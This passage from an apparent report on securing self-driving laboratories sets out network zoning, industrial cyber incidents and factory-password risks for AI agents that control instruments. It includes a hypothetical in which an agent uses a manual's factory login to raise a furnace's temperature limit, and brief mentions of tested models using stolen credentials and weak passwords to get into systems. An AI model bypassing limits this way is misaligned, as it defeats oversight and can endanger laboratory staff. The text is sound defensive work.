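CISA prefers designs in which the control network pushes that data out. An instrument PC would send its readings to a staging server in the buffer zone, and the AI would read the copy there, so it would never need a standing connection to the instrument. If the AI recommends a change, engineers can put the recommendation through their usual change-approval process. In one of CISA's examples, a system with read-only access to data from the control network recommends when to take equipment down for maintenance.

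This works well for an agent that gives advice, but an agent in a self-driving laboratory also has to send its next experiment to the instruments, often without a person approving each step. CISA does not rule this out, but it recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also recommends adding points at which a person must step in. A single AutoDNA cycle involves thousands of hardware operations, so a person could not sensibly approve each one, but could approve the plan for a campaign and any change to its operating limits.

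A laboratory can therefore follow most of CISA's design and add one restricted inbound path. The laboratory network pushes data out, the agent reads copies of it, and the agent's requests come back in only through the command gateway. This is still riskier than an advisory system, and the gateway has to offset much of the added risk.

### Twenty devices and 380 connections

Suppose a laboratory has 20 devices. There is one agent server, one command gateway and six instrument PCs, each with its own controller. The safety system has a controller and a display panel, and the building systems have a server and three controllers for fans and dampers.

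On a flat network of 20 devices, each device can open a connection to the other 19, so there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible directed connections. A connection from the agent server to the furnace PC counts separately from one in the opposite direction. The agent server can contact every fan, every furnace and the safety system directly.

The laboratory now gives each kind of device its own zone and blocks every connection not listed below. Replies may return over a permitted connection, except on the one-way link from the safety system.

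| Zone | Devices | Connections that its devices may open | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent server | 1 | To the command gateway | 1 |
| Command gateway | 1 | To each instrument PC | 6 |
| Instrument PCs | 6 | Each to its own controller | 6 |
| Controllers | 6 | None | 0 |
| Safety system | 2 | Controller to its panel, and status to the gateway over a one-way link | 2 |
| Building systems | 4 | Server to its three controllers | 3 |

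Only 18 of the 380 connections remain, and the agent server can contact only one host, the command gateway. No chain of permitted connections leads from the agent to the safety system or the fans, but the agent can reach the six instrument controllers by a checked route.

An agent or attacker that took over the gateway could bypass the check and reach the six PCs and, through them, the six controllers. The gateway therefore needs better protection than anything else in the buffer zone, and the equipment still needs physical limits in case that protection fails.

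Following NCSC's advice on direction would reverse six of the connections and leave the total at 18. Each instrument PC would request its next approved job from the gateway, and neither the gateway nor the agent server could open a connection to an instrument PC. This protects the PCs from intrusion but does not make the jobs safer, because the gateway's reply could still contain a bad job.

Default deny also scales better. Adding one more instrument, with its own PC and controller, would create 82 more possible connections on the flat network, whereas the divided network would need only two new rules.

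The division also makes it easier to shut the agent out. NCSC recommends planning how to isolate a control network, and notes that on a flat network the main option is to cut every outside connection. On the divided network, staff could remove the single rule that lets the agent server contact the gateway and leave the other 17 connections working. The furnace would still need a way to finish its run or cool down without new commands. CISA's zero trust guide recommends that each zone be able to keep its critical functions running with little outside help. A control network that gets its network addresses from a campus service would not meet that recommendation.

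### One extra network card

Now suppose a researcher wants to copy furnace data to a shared drive. The researcher fits a second network card to the furnace PC and plugs it into the office network, where the agent server is also connected. The network diagram still shows 18 connections, but the agent server can now directly contact the furnace PC, which has a path to the furnace controller. None of this traffic passes through the gateway or the firewall.

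The damage the card can do depends on the rules inside the instrument zone. In the example, each PC may contact only its own controller, so the new path leads to one furnace. Many networks have firewalls only between zones and let devices within a zone communicate freely. If the six PCs could communicate freely, 30 more connections would be possible, and the furnace PC would provide a path to the other five.

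| Network | Hosts the agent server can contact directly | Instrument controllers it can reach without the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 19 | 6 |
| Divided | 1 | 0 |
| Divided, with second card and rules for each device | 2 | 1 |
| Divided, with second card and free traffic among instrument PCs | 2 | 6 |

If the PCs can communicate freely with each other, one network card costing a few pounds restores a path to every instrument controller. The agent would still have to gain control of the furnace PC, so the path does not guarantee an accident. But the laboratory would be relying on that PC's login instead of the barrier its staff thought was in place.

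The card could also connect to the building network. This would create a path from the gateway through the furnace PC and the building server to the fans. The agent, which previously had no route to the ventilation, could then reach it by taking over the gateway and those two computers.

Microsegmentation means setting network rules for individual devices. NCSC gives the example of a sensor that is allowed to contact its own controller and nothing else in its zone. These rules take more work to maintain, but they keep a mistake at one bench from exposing the rest of the laboratory. The extra work is probably worthwhile for a furnace or a gas cabinet, but may not be for a row of microscopes.

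Stouffer and colleagues warn that changes made for operational reasons can, over time, leave security gaps that may become backdoors into the control network. Monitoring at the firewall would miss the second network card's traffic, which bypasses the firewall, so someone has to compare the actual cables, cards and wireless links with the diagram. The laboratory should also give researchers an approved way to copy their data, since otherwise someone is likely to install another card.

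### Zones or identities?

Critics object that layered zones allow too much trust in anyone already inside. Under the alternative, called *zero trust*, a system checks each request based on who or what is making it and the current risk, rather than trusting it because it comes from the right network. Stouffer and colleagues explain that a firewall between zones does not stop an intruder from moving around within a zone, and cloud services have made the edges of networks harder to define. The furnace PC with two cards illustrates both problems.

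Defenders of zones reply that much industrial equipment cannot tell whether a message comes from an authorised engineer or an intruder. According to CISA's zero trust guide, most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. Extra checks can also delay time-sensitive commands, and a failed login could keep an operator from shutting down equipment in an emergency.

The government guides combine segmentation with zero trust. CISA's guide says that applying office-style zero trust to OT wholesale is neither reasonable nor feasible, and that segmentation is often the primary line of defence. It also says that traditional perimeter defences are insufficient. Stouffer and colleagues suggest applying zero trust in the buffer zone and at levels 3 to 5, where computers can usually support it. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* describes a maturing consensus and cites a 2024 ISA paper on reaching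 zero trust goals with the IEC 62443 standards. Nozomi sells security products for these networks, so it has an interest in customers adopting both approaches.

For AI agents, the strongest reason to keep zones is that an agent may hold a valid credential, possibly a stolen one, as in Anthropic's tests. A controller that accepts the credential will also accept the agent's command, but the credential is of little use if the agent cannot connect to the controller. However, zones cannot distinguish a sensible request from a reckless one on the same permitted route, or one agent from another on the same server.

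A laboratory should probably use network zones to protect its controllers and identity checks to control who can use the gateway and the instrument PCs. Each agent needs its own account, with rights only to the instruments in its campaign. CISA's guide also advises against linking the identity systems of the office and control networks. A university that uses one campus login for everything would have to give researchers a separate login for the instruments. This is inconvenient, but it prevents someone who steals an email password from using it to log in to the furnace PC.

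The network's access rules need an exception for emergencies. CISA's guide describes emergency access as non-negotiable and suggests special accounts for it, with strict auditing. NCSC says any attempt to use such an account should trigger the most serious alarm. The agent should have no access to these accounts, and a physical stop button should work without an account.

### Cloud laboratories, vendors and old instruments

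A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send their requests over the internet. It can accept these requests without connecting customers to its instruments. Customers can leave a request in the buffer zone, where the gateway checks it and the instrument PCs collect the approved job. Ginkgo's laboratory already worked partly this way, since GPT-5 never commanded an instrument directly.

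The delay from collecting jobs would hardly matter for plates that run for hours, but it matters more for an agent that adjusts an X-ray experiment midway. For such work, a fast local controller could make adjustments within limits the laboratory approved in advance, while the agent sets the broader plan. If the scheduler runs in the cloud, the laboratory also needs a local way to end each run safely when the connection fails. CISA's guidance on AI recommends writing security duties into cloud contracts and keeping a fallback to conventional automation or manual control.

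Vendors also object, because they want remote access to diagnose faults, and a laboratory that refuses may wait days for an engineer. NCSC warns that with a simple remote connection into a flat network, a contractor servicing designated equipment can also reach every other device. It proposes a brokered connection, in which the vendor logs in to a jump host, a well-protected computer in the buffer zone that relays the session to one instrument.

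Staff can open this access for an agreed maintenance window and close it afterwards. CISA's zero trust guide recommends that the jump host require a second proof of identity, such as a code or security key, and suggests recording the sessions. NCSC advises using one shared service for all vendors, because separate connections are harder to maintain. A research group with no network specialist would struggle to run even one jump host, so the university's computing service is better placed to provide it. The laboratory should settle the arrangement before it buys an instrument, while it still has some influence over the vendor.

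Old instruments are harder to deal with because their PCs may depend on operating systems that no longer receive security updates, and a research group may not be able to afford to replace a working instrument because of its PC. NCSC advises treating obsolete products as untrusted, even when they run up-to-date software on an obsolete operating system. They should not enforce security controls, so the program that checks the agent's temperature requests should not run on an old furnace PC.

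The usual response is to isolate the instrument by putting it in its own zone, placing a modern device in front of it to inspect incoming traffic, and permitting only the few connections it needs. The NCSC regards this as a temporary measure and wants a date for replacement, but in an academic laboratory it could easily last ten years. This may be acceptable for an old spectrometer whose worst failure is a lost result. But an old PC that can raise the temperature limit of the furnace it controls should not take commands from an agent until the furnace has a cut-out that the PC cannot change.

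## What do industrial incidents show about failed segmentation?

The furnace PC with a second network card was an invented example, but real control networks have had similar connections. Five intrusions made public since 2014 are documented in enough detail to compare. They hit a German steelworks, three Ukrainian power companies, a heating utility in Lviv, the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline, and a heat and power plant in Poland. In four of them, intruders got past a boundary that should have kept them away from the machinery. At Colonial they apparently did not, but the company stopped its pipeline because it could not be sure.

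### Between the office and the plant

*Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014*, the annual report of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), briefly describes an attack on a steelworks with separate office and production networks. The attackers deceived staff by email to get into the office network, then worked their way into the production networks. Control components, and sometimes whole installations, began to fail. As a result, staff could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered massive damage.

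The entry gives no date, company name or recommendation, and does not explain what connected the networks. *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, a case study by Lee, Assante and Conway, takes its details from the same public report, so it does not independently confirm the story.

BSI says the attackers had detailed knowledge of the controls and the production process, but it does not say they meant to wreck the furnace. The damage occurred because the furnace could not be shut down normally, a failure that could also happen without an attacker.

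Colonial's pipeline runs for 5,500 miles and carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, staff found the company's office systems infected with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. In sworn testimony published in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, said a control room supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down that morning. According to the prepared testimony quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, the aim was to keep the malware out of the control network, "if it had not already" spread there.

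For days, Colonial did not know whether the attackers had entered its control systems. Staff also feared a physical attack, so they drove 29,000 miles along the pipeline, more than five times its length, and read pressure gauges by hand. The pipeline was shut down from Friday to the following Wednesday, and one senator said nearly 16,000 filling stations had no fuel. A month later, the investigators Colonial had hired had still found no evidence that the attackers had entered the control systems.

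The attackers probably came in through an old remote-access profile that needed only a password and that nobody was supposed to be using. WaterISAC (2021), which shares security information among US water utilities, relayed a Bloomberg report that the intrusion began on 29 April, eight days before Colonial noticed it. Colonial had paid specialists to try to break in, but these penetration tests missed the profile. Blount doubted that a security review offered by the government would have found it either, because the review is a questionnaire, which can only cover connections that the person filling it in knows about.

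The hearing produced no official recommendations on segmentation. Colonial hired specialists to improve the separation of its control systems, and Blount agreed that remote access should require a second proof of identity. He also said Colonial needed some of its office systems to run the pipeline safely and had to restore them before restarting. A better firewall would not have solved that problem. In the meantime, Colonial ran small sections by hand, relying partly on older employees who remembered how.

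### Remote access and a flat network

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies, hitting all three within 30 minutes. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official US account, is based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The interviewers could not independently review the technical evidence, but the staff's accounts supported one another.

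The Ukrainian power companies could operate their equipment remotely, and a login seems to have been the main barrier to doing so. The companies believe the attackers had obtained valid credentials beforehand. Several people then operated the circuit breakers from outside, using the same kind of remote access as the companies. They also erased software and disabled communication devices at substations, probably to slow the repairs. According to eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber Attack*, which summarises the electricity industry's analysis, the companies restored power within a few hours.

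Much of CISA's advice matches the later guidance on zones, including isolating control networks, using one-way links where they are enough, and opening remote access only briefly. CISA also warns against relying on a software "read only" setting instead of a one-way link, and recommends shutdown plans that assume the control system is working against the operators.

Lviv's heating utility had less separation inside its network. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) describes the attack of 22 and 23 January 2024, using details from Ukraine's security service. The intruders may have entered nine months earlier through a router that faced the internet. The utility had not adequately separated its four management servers from its heating controllers, and fixed network routes let the intruders' computers send commands straight to the controllers.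 Its network was therefore close to the flat network with 380 possible connections. During the attack, the controllers reported false measurements, the heating ran incorrectly, and operators could no longer fully monitor it.

Sources disagree about how many people lost their heating. Graham and colleagues report that the attack cut heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in sub-zero temperatures and that repairs took almost two days. Ukraine's security service confirmed the attack but said that it affected more than 600 households and that recovery was quick, according to The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*. If each building had 50 flats, the first figure would be about 50 times the second.

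Trout's *FrostyGoop. A second look at the Lviv heating incident* relays a critique that puts the damage at 324 heating units, with full service restored after 13 hours. The critique also casts doubt on whether the devices in question controlled the heating at all. It deserves caution because Trout sells security products and reports it second-hand, but the early reports were uncertain too. Kraevskaya's *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack* reports that Lviv's mayor initially described a malfunction with suspected outside interference.

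The attack is reasonably well established, but its size is not. The finding about segmentation does not depend on the number of buildings, although it comes from one investigation. Graham and colleagues recommend a defensible network design, secure remote access, monitoring of the control network (which their employer, Dragos, sells), a response plan, and fixing vulnerabilities in order of risk.

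### A private network with strangers on it

The fullest account of a crossing between network segments comes from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, in its 2026 report *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The report concerns a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The plant's steam turbine and water treatment system stopped on the morning of 29 December, while attacks were hitting some 30 renewable energy sites elsewhere in the country. Operators reacted quickly, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

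The intruder failed to log in to the plant's firewall but was already behind it, having come through a private mobile network that an electricity distributor used to exchange data with wind farms and other producers. The network was separate from the public internet, but a configuration error let any device on it contact any other. Someone who had broken into a wind farm could therefore reach the heat plant, although the two sites had no reason to communicate.

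One controller inside the plant had a built-in modem and still had its factory password. It linked the private network to the plant's supervisory system and other controllers, so it was equivalent to the furnace PC with two network cards.

As a security measure, the distributor required its data exchange with the wind farm to use a serial line, a simple link that carries one kind of message, and the wind farm complied. But nobody had set requirements for the interface technicians used to configure the wind farm's mobile router, and that interface was reachable from the wind farm's ordinary network.

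The plant's staff first blamed a contractor, because maintenance was under way, and they reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of other attacks that day, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Staff had restored the controllers to factory settings, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. They had begun repairs at about 7:30, while the intruder remained active in the network until about 10:10.

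CERT Polska recommends blocking devices on such a private network from contacting each other unless they need to, and allowing only listed connections from that network to the control network. An organisation that cannot check how someone else has configured the private network should trust it no more than the internet. CERT Polska asked other users about their setups and found that the same error is common in Poland.

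### The doubtful case of Oldsmar

Lists of attacks on industrial equipment often include an incident at the water plant in Oldsmar, a small city in Florida. On 8 February 2021, the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced that an intruder had taken control of a computer at the plant three days earlier. He said the intruder had raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that controls acidity, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator saw the cursor move and quickly restored the setting. Within days, a joint warning from US agencies described the intrusion as fact.

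In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, told a conference that it had been a non-event and that the likely cause was the employee officials had praised for catching it. The FBI then said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. Someone may still have broken in, but there is too little evidence to count Oldsmar as a failure of segmentation.

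Whoever moved the cursor at Oldsmar, the software accepted a setting 111 times the normal one. Officials said that other safeguards would have caught the change before the water reached anyone, but a limit on the setting would have blocked the change whether it came from an intruder, a careless employee or an AI agent.

### What recurs

| Case | Boundary people relied on | What connected the two sides | Physical effect | Main advice |
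|---|---|---|---|---|
| German steelworks (reported 2014) | Separate office and production networks | Not published | Massive damage after a blast furnace could not shut down normally | None in the entry |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Login for remote access | Remote-control tools and valid credentials | About 225,000 customers lost power | Isolate control networks, use one-way links, open remote access only briefly |
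| Colonial, 2021 | Separate office and control networks | No crossing found; an old remote-access profile led into the office network | Precautionary shutdown from Friday to Wednesday | No official advice; the company reworked its defences |
| Lviv, 2024 | Router facing the internet | Fixed routes to the controllers | Loss of heating, scale disputed | Better network design, monitoring and remote access |
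| Poland, 2025 | Firewall and a private mobile network | A controller with a modem | Turbine and water treatment stopped; customers kept their supply | Treat the private network as untrusted |
| Oldsmar, 2021 (doubtful) | Login for remote access | Possibly nothing | A setting changed briefly | Tighter remote access, advised before the doubts emerged |

If Oldsmar is excluded, the intruders in four of the five remaining cases (all but the steelworks) used or obtained credentials that the systems accepted, though for Ukraine this is what the companies believe. A login therefore offered little protection once an intruder had the password.

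The same four also had intruders inside before anyone responded: for eight days at Colonial, eleven days at the Polish plant, months in Ukraine and possibly nine months in Lviv. Recording events did not guarantee that anyone would look at them. The Polish plant's network logs had captured some of the intruder's exploration more than a week before the turbine stopped.

Remote access set up for legitimate work played a part in three cases: Ukraine, Colonial and Poland. Lviv would be a fourth if its internet-facing router counts as remote access.

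The Colonial and Poland cases each clearly involved a connection that people had forgotten or never properly considered. The fixed routes in Lviv may be another example, but Graham and colleagues do not report whether staff knew about them. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the steelworks had a connection of this kind.

None of the five incident reports documents a user account shared by several people. The closest case is Oldsmar, where the plant's computers shared one password for remote access, according to a notice from Massachusetts regulators. These incidents are therefore not good evidence against shared accounts, but a laboratory should still avoid them because they make it hard to work out which person or agent sent a command.

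### How well the cases fit a laboratory

The attackers behind these incidents had to break in, and at least some of them spent weeks or months preparing to do damage. A laboratory agent starts inside, with an account, a task and permitted access to some of the equipment, and as far as anyone knows, it has no goal of harming the laboratory.

This weakens the lessons about keeping outsiders out. A second proof of identity would probably have stopped the intruders at Colonial's old profile, but it would not restrain an agent that the laboratory has logged in. It is still worth having because an outsider might try to take over the agent.

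The long delays before detection in these incidents are also a poor guide to accidents caused by AI agents. The Polish plant had eleven days to notice something, whereas the agents in Booz Allen's test needed only about 16 minutes. Staff who review the logs weekly could explain an accident at that speed but could not prevent it. The attackers in Ukraine also sabotaged the repairs, which an agent without hostile instructions is less likely to do.

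Forgotten connections matter even more with AI agents than with human intruders, because an intruder has to discover such a connection from outside, while an agent may already be on the network it leads from. The agent may come across the connection while looking for a way to finish a task, as Anthropic's models did with the internet in their 2026 tests. A laboratory should check each instrument for modems and service connections that the vendor may have installed, since these can bypass the laboratory's firewall as the mobile network bypassed the Polish plant's.

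Barriers inside the network also matter more for containing an agent. Lviv's outer router was the main barrier between the attackers and the controllers, and an agent would start behind such a router.

Experienced operators at the Polish plant first mistook the attack for a contractor's error. Researchers who rearrange their benches every week will find it even easier to blame a script or a student. They should send the logs to a separate system that the agent cannot alter and that a hurried factory reset will not erase. They should also cut off the agent's access before starting repairs, because it may otherwise keep sending commands to equipment that somebody is trying to fix.

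In his Senate testimony, Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, said that even a one percent chance of compromised control systems justified stopping the pipeline, which carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. Most laboratories would lose only a few nights of experiments by stopping. A laboratory can therefore justify stopping on a much weaker suspicion, provided that it can stop safely, which the German blast furnace incident shows may not be possible.

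A 2013 incident in Austria's electricity grid, which had no known attacker, may be the closest parallel to an agent's honest mistake. Operators noticed strange traffic in their control networks. According to *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014*, the traffic probably came from a control command that someone sent while bringing part of a gas network in southern Germany into service. The command reached the Austrian networks, where some components had no defined way to handle it and sent it round in an endless loop. Operators kept the grid stable only with great effort. The traffic also overflowed the logs, so investigators could not establish the cause for certain.

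That command was presumably legitimate on the network where it began, and it caused trouble only because it could travel beyond that network. An agent could make the same kind of mistake, without intending harm, by sending a valid command for one instrument to a network where another device also receives it. A boundary that passed only the expected messages to the expected device would help prevent this.

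### What the public record leaves out

An incident enters the public record only if somebody notices it, recognises what it is and decides to publish it. In 2014, BSI noted that German companies had no duty to report serious incidents to it. It also cited a study of industrial espionage in which victims involved outside experts or authorities in only about a quarter of cases, and told police or prosecutors in only 5%. Those figures concern stolen information rather than damaged machinery, and reporting rules have since tightened. US pipeline companies, for example, had to start reporting cyberattacks after the Colonial shutdown.

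Incidents that affect customers are more likely to be publicised. All the cases except the steelworks involved power, heat or fuel, and three of the five happened in Ukraine or neighbouring Poland. The US government has attributed the 2015 power cuts to Russian state hackers. These cases probably make the typical intruder seem more skilled and hostile than is true, and they underrepresent small accidents, which may be the most common kind of incident in a laboratory. The Polish stoppage would have counted as a contractor's error if CERT Polska had not investigated it.

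Successful segmentation is even harder to see, because intrusions that stop at the office network are seldom reported as industrial incidents. In Ukraine, attackers also broke into three organisations that suffered no operational effects, but CISA does not say whether segmentation protected them. The five cases therefore cannot show how often segmentation fails or how much it lowers the risk.

Industrial incidents are useful mainly as a list of places to check: an old remote-access profile, a modem inside a controller, a fixed route that nobody has reviewed, or a configuration page on the wrong network. CERT Polska also urges organisations to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. A laboratory could apply this advice by recording every time a heater changes temperature or a pump stops without a known reason, and comparing those times with the agent's log. Most entries would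 probably be ordinary faults.

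## What do devices with factory passwords do to these barriers?

The controller that let an intruder into the Polish heat plant still had its factory password. Many manufacturers ship every unit of a product with the same username and password, called a default credential, and often print it in the manual. Default credentials undermine segmentation because network rules only limit which computers can contact a furnace controller. The controller's login limits what those computers can do once connected, so if the password is public, any computer that can contact the controller can also run the furnace.

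### Why factory passwords persist

Default passwords make installation easier, because a technician can set up forty identical controllers with one password. The customer may never open the settings page afterwards. Default passwords also let the vendor's service engineers get into a broken instrument without tracking down whoever chose the password. Owners have a reason to keep the default too, because forgetting a new password may mean wiping the controller and setting it up again.

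A simple controller may store only one account, or none, so the laboratory cannot give each researcher and each agent a separate login. On other devices, the maker has fixed the password in the firmware, so the laboratory cannot change it.

According to CISA's *How Manufacturers Can Protect Customers by Eliminating Default Passwords* (2023), years of evidence show that relying on thousands of customers to change their passwords is not enough. The alert links to a US warning on the same subject from June 2013.

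### Three faults that need different repairs

People use "default password" loosely for several problems. A *shared factory password* opens every unit whose owner has not changed it. Installers can create the same problem by using one password at every site. A *weak chosen password* is one the owner set but a stranger could guess. Anyone who can connect to an *interface with no password* can control the device.

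Replacing a shared or guessable password with a strong, unique one fixes that weakness, but it doesn't protect an interface that has no login. A laboratory that searches only for unchanged factory passwords could therefore miss a settings page that requires no password.

### Water controllers, a dam and wind farms

In November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps began breaking into controllers in the US made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The controllers were reachable from the internet and had either the factory password or none. According to *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (FBI and CISA, 2023; updated 2024), the group had compromised at least 75 devices by January 2024, including at least 34 belonging to water and wastewater facilities.

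The attackers replaced the control programs with ones that had no inputs or outputs, so the controllers stopped working as intended. They also covered the screens with a political message, which hid the readings, and changed settings to keep operators from repairing the devices remotely. The group's claims about its attacks are unreliable, since the FBI and CISA found that several of those it made about attacks in Israel were false.

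The Norwegian case involved a poorly chosen password. In April 2025, intruders fully opened a valve at the Risevatnet dam in south-western Norway, and nobody noticed for four hours. heise online's *Cyberattack* relays an account from the security company Claroty, which attributes the intrusion to a weak password on a control panel that was easy to reach over the web. Norway's Police Security Service (PST) and its petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, do not mention a password in their accounts, so this detail rests on Claroty's.

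The open valve released 497 litres per second more than the required minimum, according to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025). Over four hours that is about 7,200 cubic metres, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools. Nobody was in danger, because the riverbed could have handled up to 20,000 litres per second. The login did not keep the attackers out, and the harm stayed small only because the valve could not release enough water to cause a flood.

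Havtil's *Need for continuous increased vigilance and heightened preparedness* reports that in August 2025 PST linked the attack to a pro-Russian hacker group and to a second attack on a Norwegian industrial system, which PST did not identify. PST's *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) calls the dam operation unsophisticated, with limited potential for damage. It attracted attention mainly because the group publicised it. A laboratory can probably expect some intruders like these, who have little skill and target whatever is open.

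The most damaging attacks using factory passwords were in Poland. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025, the same day as the attack on the heat plant described earlier. The attackers used default credentials on substation controllers from two makers, protection relays in two cases, some operator PCs, and the serial device servers at every affected farm. These servers are small boxes that connect equipment with a serial port to a network, and laboratories use similar ones for balances and pumps.

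The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska thinks the attackers could have disrupted generation as well, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid.

The operator PCs provide the best evidence that changing a password helps. The attackers got into PCs that still had the password set during installation and damaged their data. They also tried to break the password on PCs whose administrator account had different credentials, but failed, and those PCs survived. CERT Polska does not give the number of PCs in each group, and the sites with different passwords may have been more careful in other ways. Still, the same attackers targeted both groups in one campaign, and such a close comparison is rare in incident reports.

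### The warnings of 2026

Attacks on exposed controllers continued in 2026. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published in April, warned about controllers from Rockwell Automation, and its July update added Schneider Electric and Siemens. The agencies describe the controllers as misconfigured and reachable from the internet, which is a wider problem than factory passwords.

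Some of the attackers' changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without the operators knowing. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. If a laboratory furnace's over-temperature alarm is part of its controller's program, anyone who can log in and edit the program can remove the alarm as well as raise the temperature.

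A new wave of attacks hit water utilities in at least seven states from 27 July, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater into the pipes. The attackers locked owners out of their controllers by "turning on and setting passwords", which implies that some controllers had no password enabled. Several victims had similar network set-ups provided by third parties, so a weakness in one installer's standard design could be repeated at all of its customers.

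On 30 July, CISA (2026) reported a significant increase in such attacks and urged owners to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible. In August, five US agencies issued a separate warning about Siemens controllers. The most targeted sectors include chemicals, critical manufacturing and water, according to *Siemens PLC a Threat Target* (gHale, 2026).

### Sequencers, mobile robots and ventilation

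There are fewer official warnings about laboratory equipment, and the best-known one concerns a software flaw rather than a factory password. In April 2023, CISA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that software on several Illumina DNA sequencers accepted network connections it should have refused. An outsider could have used the flaw to take control of an instrument, change its settings or alter its results. Illumina issued a fix, and the FDA had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw.

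If a sequencer's PC shares a network zone with the PC that runs a furnace, a hijacked sequencer can be used to reach the furnace's PC, even though the sequencer itself will not start a fire.

Robots and building controls have had similar faults. Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines and other goods around hospitals. In April 2022, CISA warned that a flaw in the server that directs them could let someone without an account take control of the robots. In 2012, intruders reached the heating and air-conditioning controls of a New Jersey company through a web address that required no password, according to an FBI bulletin from that year. Laboratory fume hoods that depend on similar controls could lose their airflow in the same way.

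These warnings show that laboratory instruments, mobile robots and ventilation can have the same weaknesses as industrial controllers, but not how common those weaknesses are. There seems to be no public count of laboratory instruments that still have their factory passwords.

### How one such device opens its zone

Suppose the six instrument PCs share a zone with no barriers inside it, and an agent has gained control of the microscope PC. If the furnace PC has its own strong password, the agent still has to get past it. If the installer used the same password on all six PCs, one login opens all of them, and the zone protects the furnace no better than it protects the microscope.

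Software can quickly try a known password on every device in a zone. In Poland, CERT Polska found signs that the attackers had at least partly automated the damage, working through the devices in order of network address.

An agent may use a factory password to get past a barrier without intending to break in. AutoDNA's code-writing agent works from instrument manuals, and the installation chapter of a manual often gives the factory login. Suppose an agent needs 140 °C but the heater's configured maximum is 120 °C. The manual describes the settings page for changing the maximum and gives its username and password. If the agent can reach that page, it can log in, raise the limit and run the experiment. Every step comes from the manual, so the agent may regard this as ordinary configuration.

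The Anthropic models that got into real companies' systems, partly through weak passwords, were looking for a way in. A chemistry agent would not need to look for one if it had a manual that listed the device's factory password.

The laboratory would also struggle to notice an agent logging in with a factory password. An alarm that counts failed logins will not go off if the first attempt succeeds, and the device's log shows only that someone used the shared account. Staff can tell the agent never to use a credential they have not given it. This takes almost no effort and may well work, but it means relying on the agent's judgment again.

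### Remedies, in order

The laboratory first needs a list of every device that accepts commands or settings over a network. For each device, it should give every way to log in, who set the password and whether the laboratory can change it. Brand names are not enough to identify a device, because the FBI and CISA note that other companies sell Unitronics controllers under their own names. The list should also cover the small devices between instruments, such as serial device servers and modems.

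An inventory does not protect equipment by itself. It also goes out of date whenever a new pump arrives, and it will miss a service account the vendor never disclosed.

**Unique credentials.** Each device should then get its own strong password, and each person and agent should get a separate account if the device can store them. For screens exposed to the internet, EPA and CISA (2024) put disconnection before passwords, because a device that nobody outside can reach is safer than one with a good password. The same order is right for any laboratory device visible from the internet. But the command gateway needs to reach the furnace PC, so that PC has to stay connected, and the next step is to give it a strong password of its own.

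Changing the factory password does not always keep an intruder out. The intruder in Poland used a mobile router to get from a wind farm towards the heat plant. The router required a new password at first login, and the installer had set one, but the intruder still logged in, and CERT Polska could not find out how. Resetting a device to factory settings may also restore the factory password, so staff who reset a controller during a repair need to change the password again before they reconnect it.

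Stored passwords are another gap. At a larger Polish heat and power plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, the remote-access device stored some users' passwords for the next computer along. According to CERT Polska, anyone logged in as one of those users could reach that computer without entering another password. A laboratory creates the same problem if it writes the furnace password into a script that the agent can read.

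A device whose password the laboratory cannot change should share a zone only with machines that need to contact it. On the divided network described earlier, a furnace controller with a fixed password would accept connections only from its own PC. Even if the password were published, an agent on the microscope PC could not use it because it could not connect to the controller.

This still leaves the furnace PC, which can send the controller any command, and the firewall. The Polish farms often had separate network segments, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that divided them. In every case, that device accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication. A laboratory that relies on segmentation should protect the firewall's login at least as well as the furnace's.

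Some devices will never have proper accounts. The laboratory can put an authenticating proxy in front of such a device. The proxy requires each user to log in individually and passes on only the connections it permits. The FBI and CISA note that this kind of gateway can require a second proof of identity even if the controller behind it cannot. Security Affairs' *CISA Warns Water Utilities* reports that in August 2026 CISA urged operators to send all necessary remote access through a gateway or similar service instead of connecting directly to a controller.

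Someone who plugs a laptop straight into the controller bypasses the proxy. The proxy also checks only who is asking, so a logged-in agent could still ask for a dangerous temperature.

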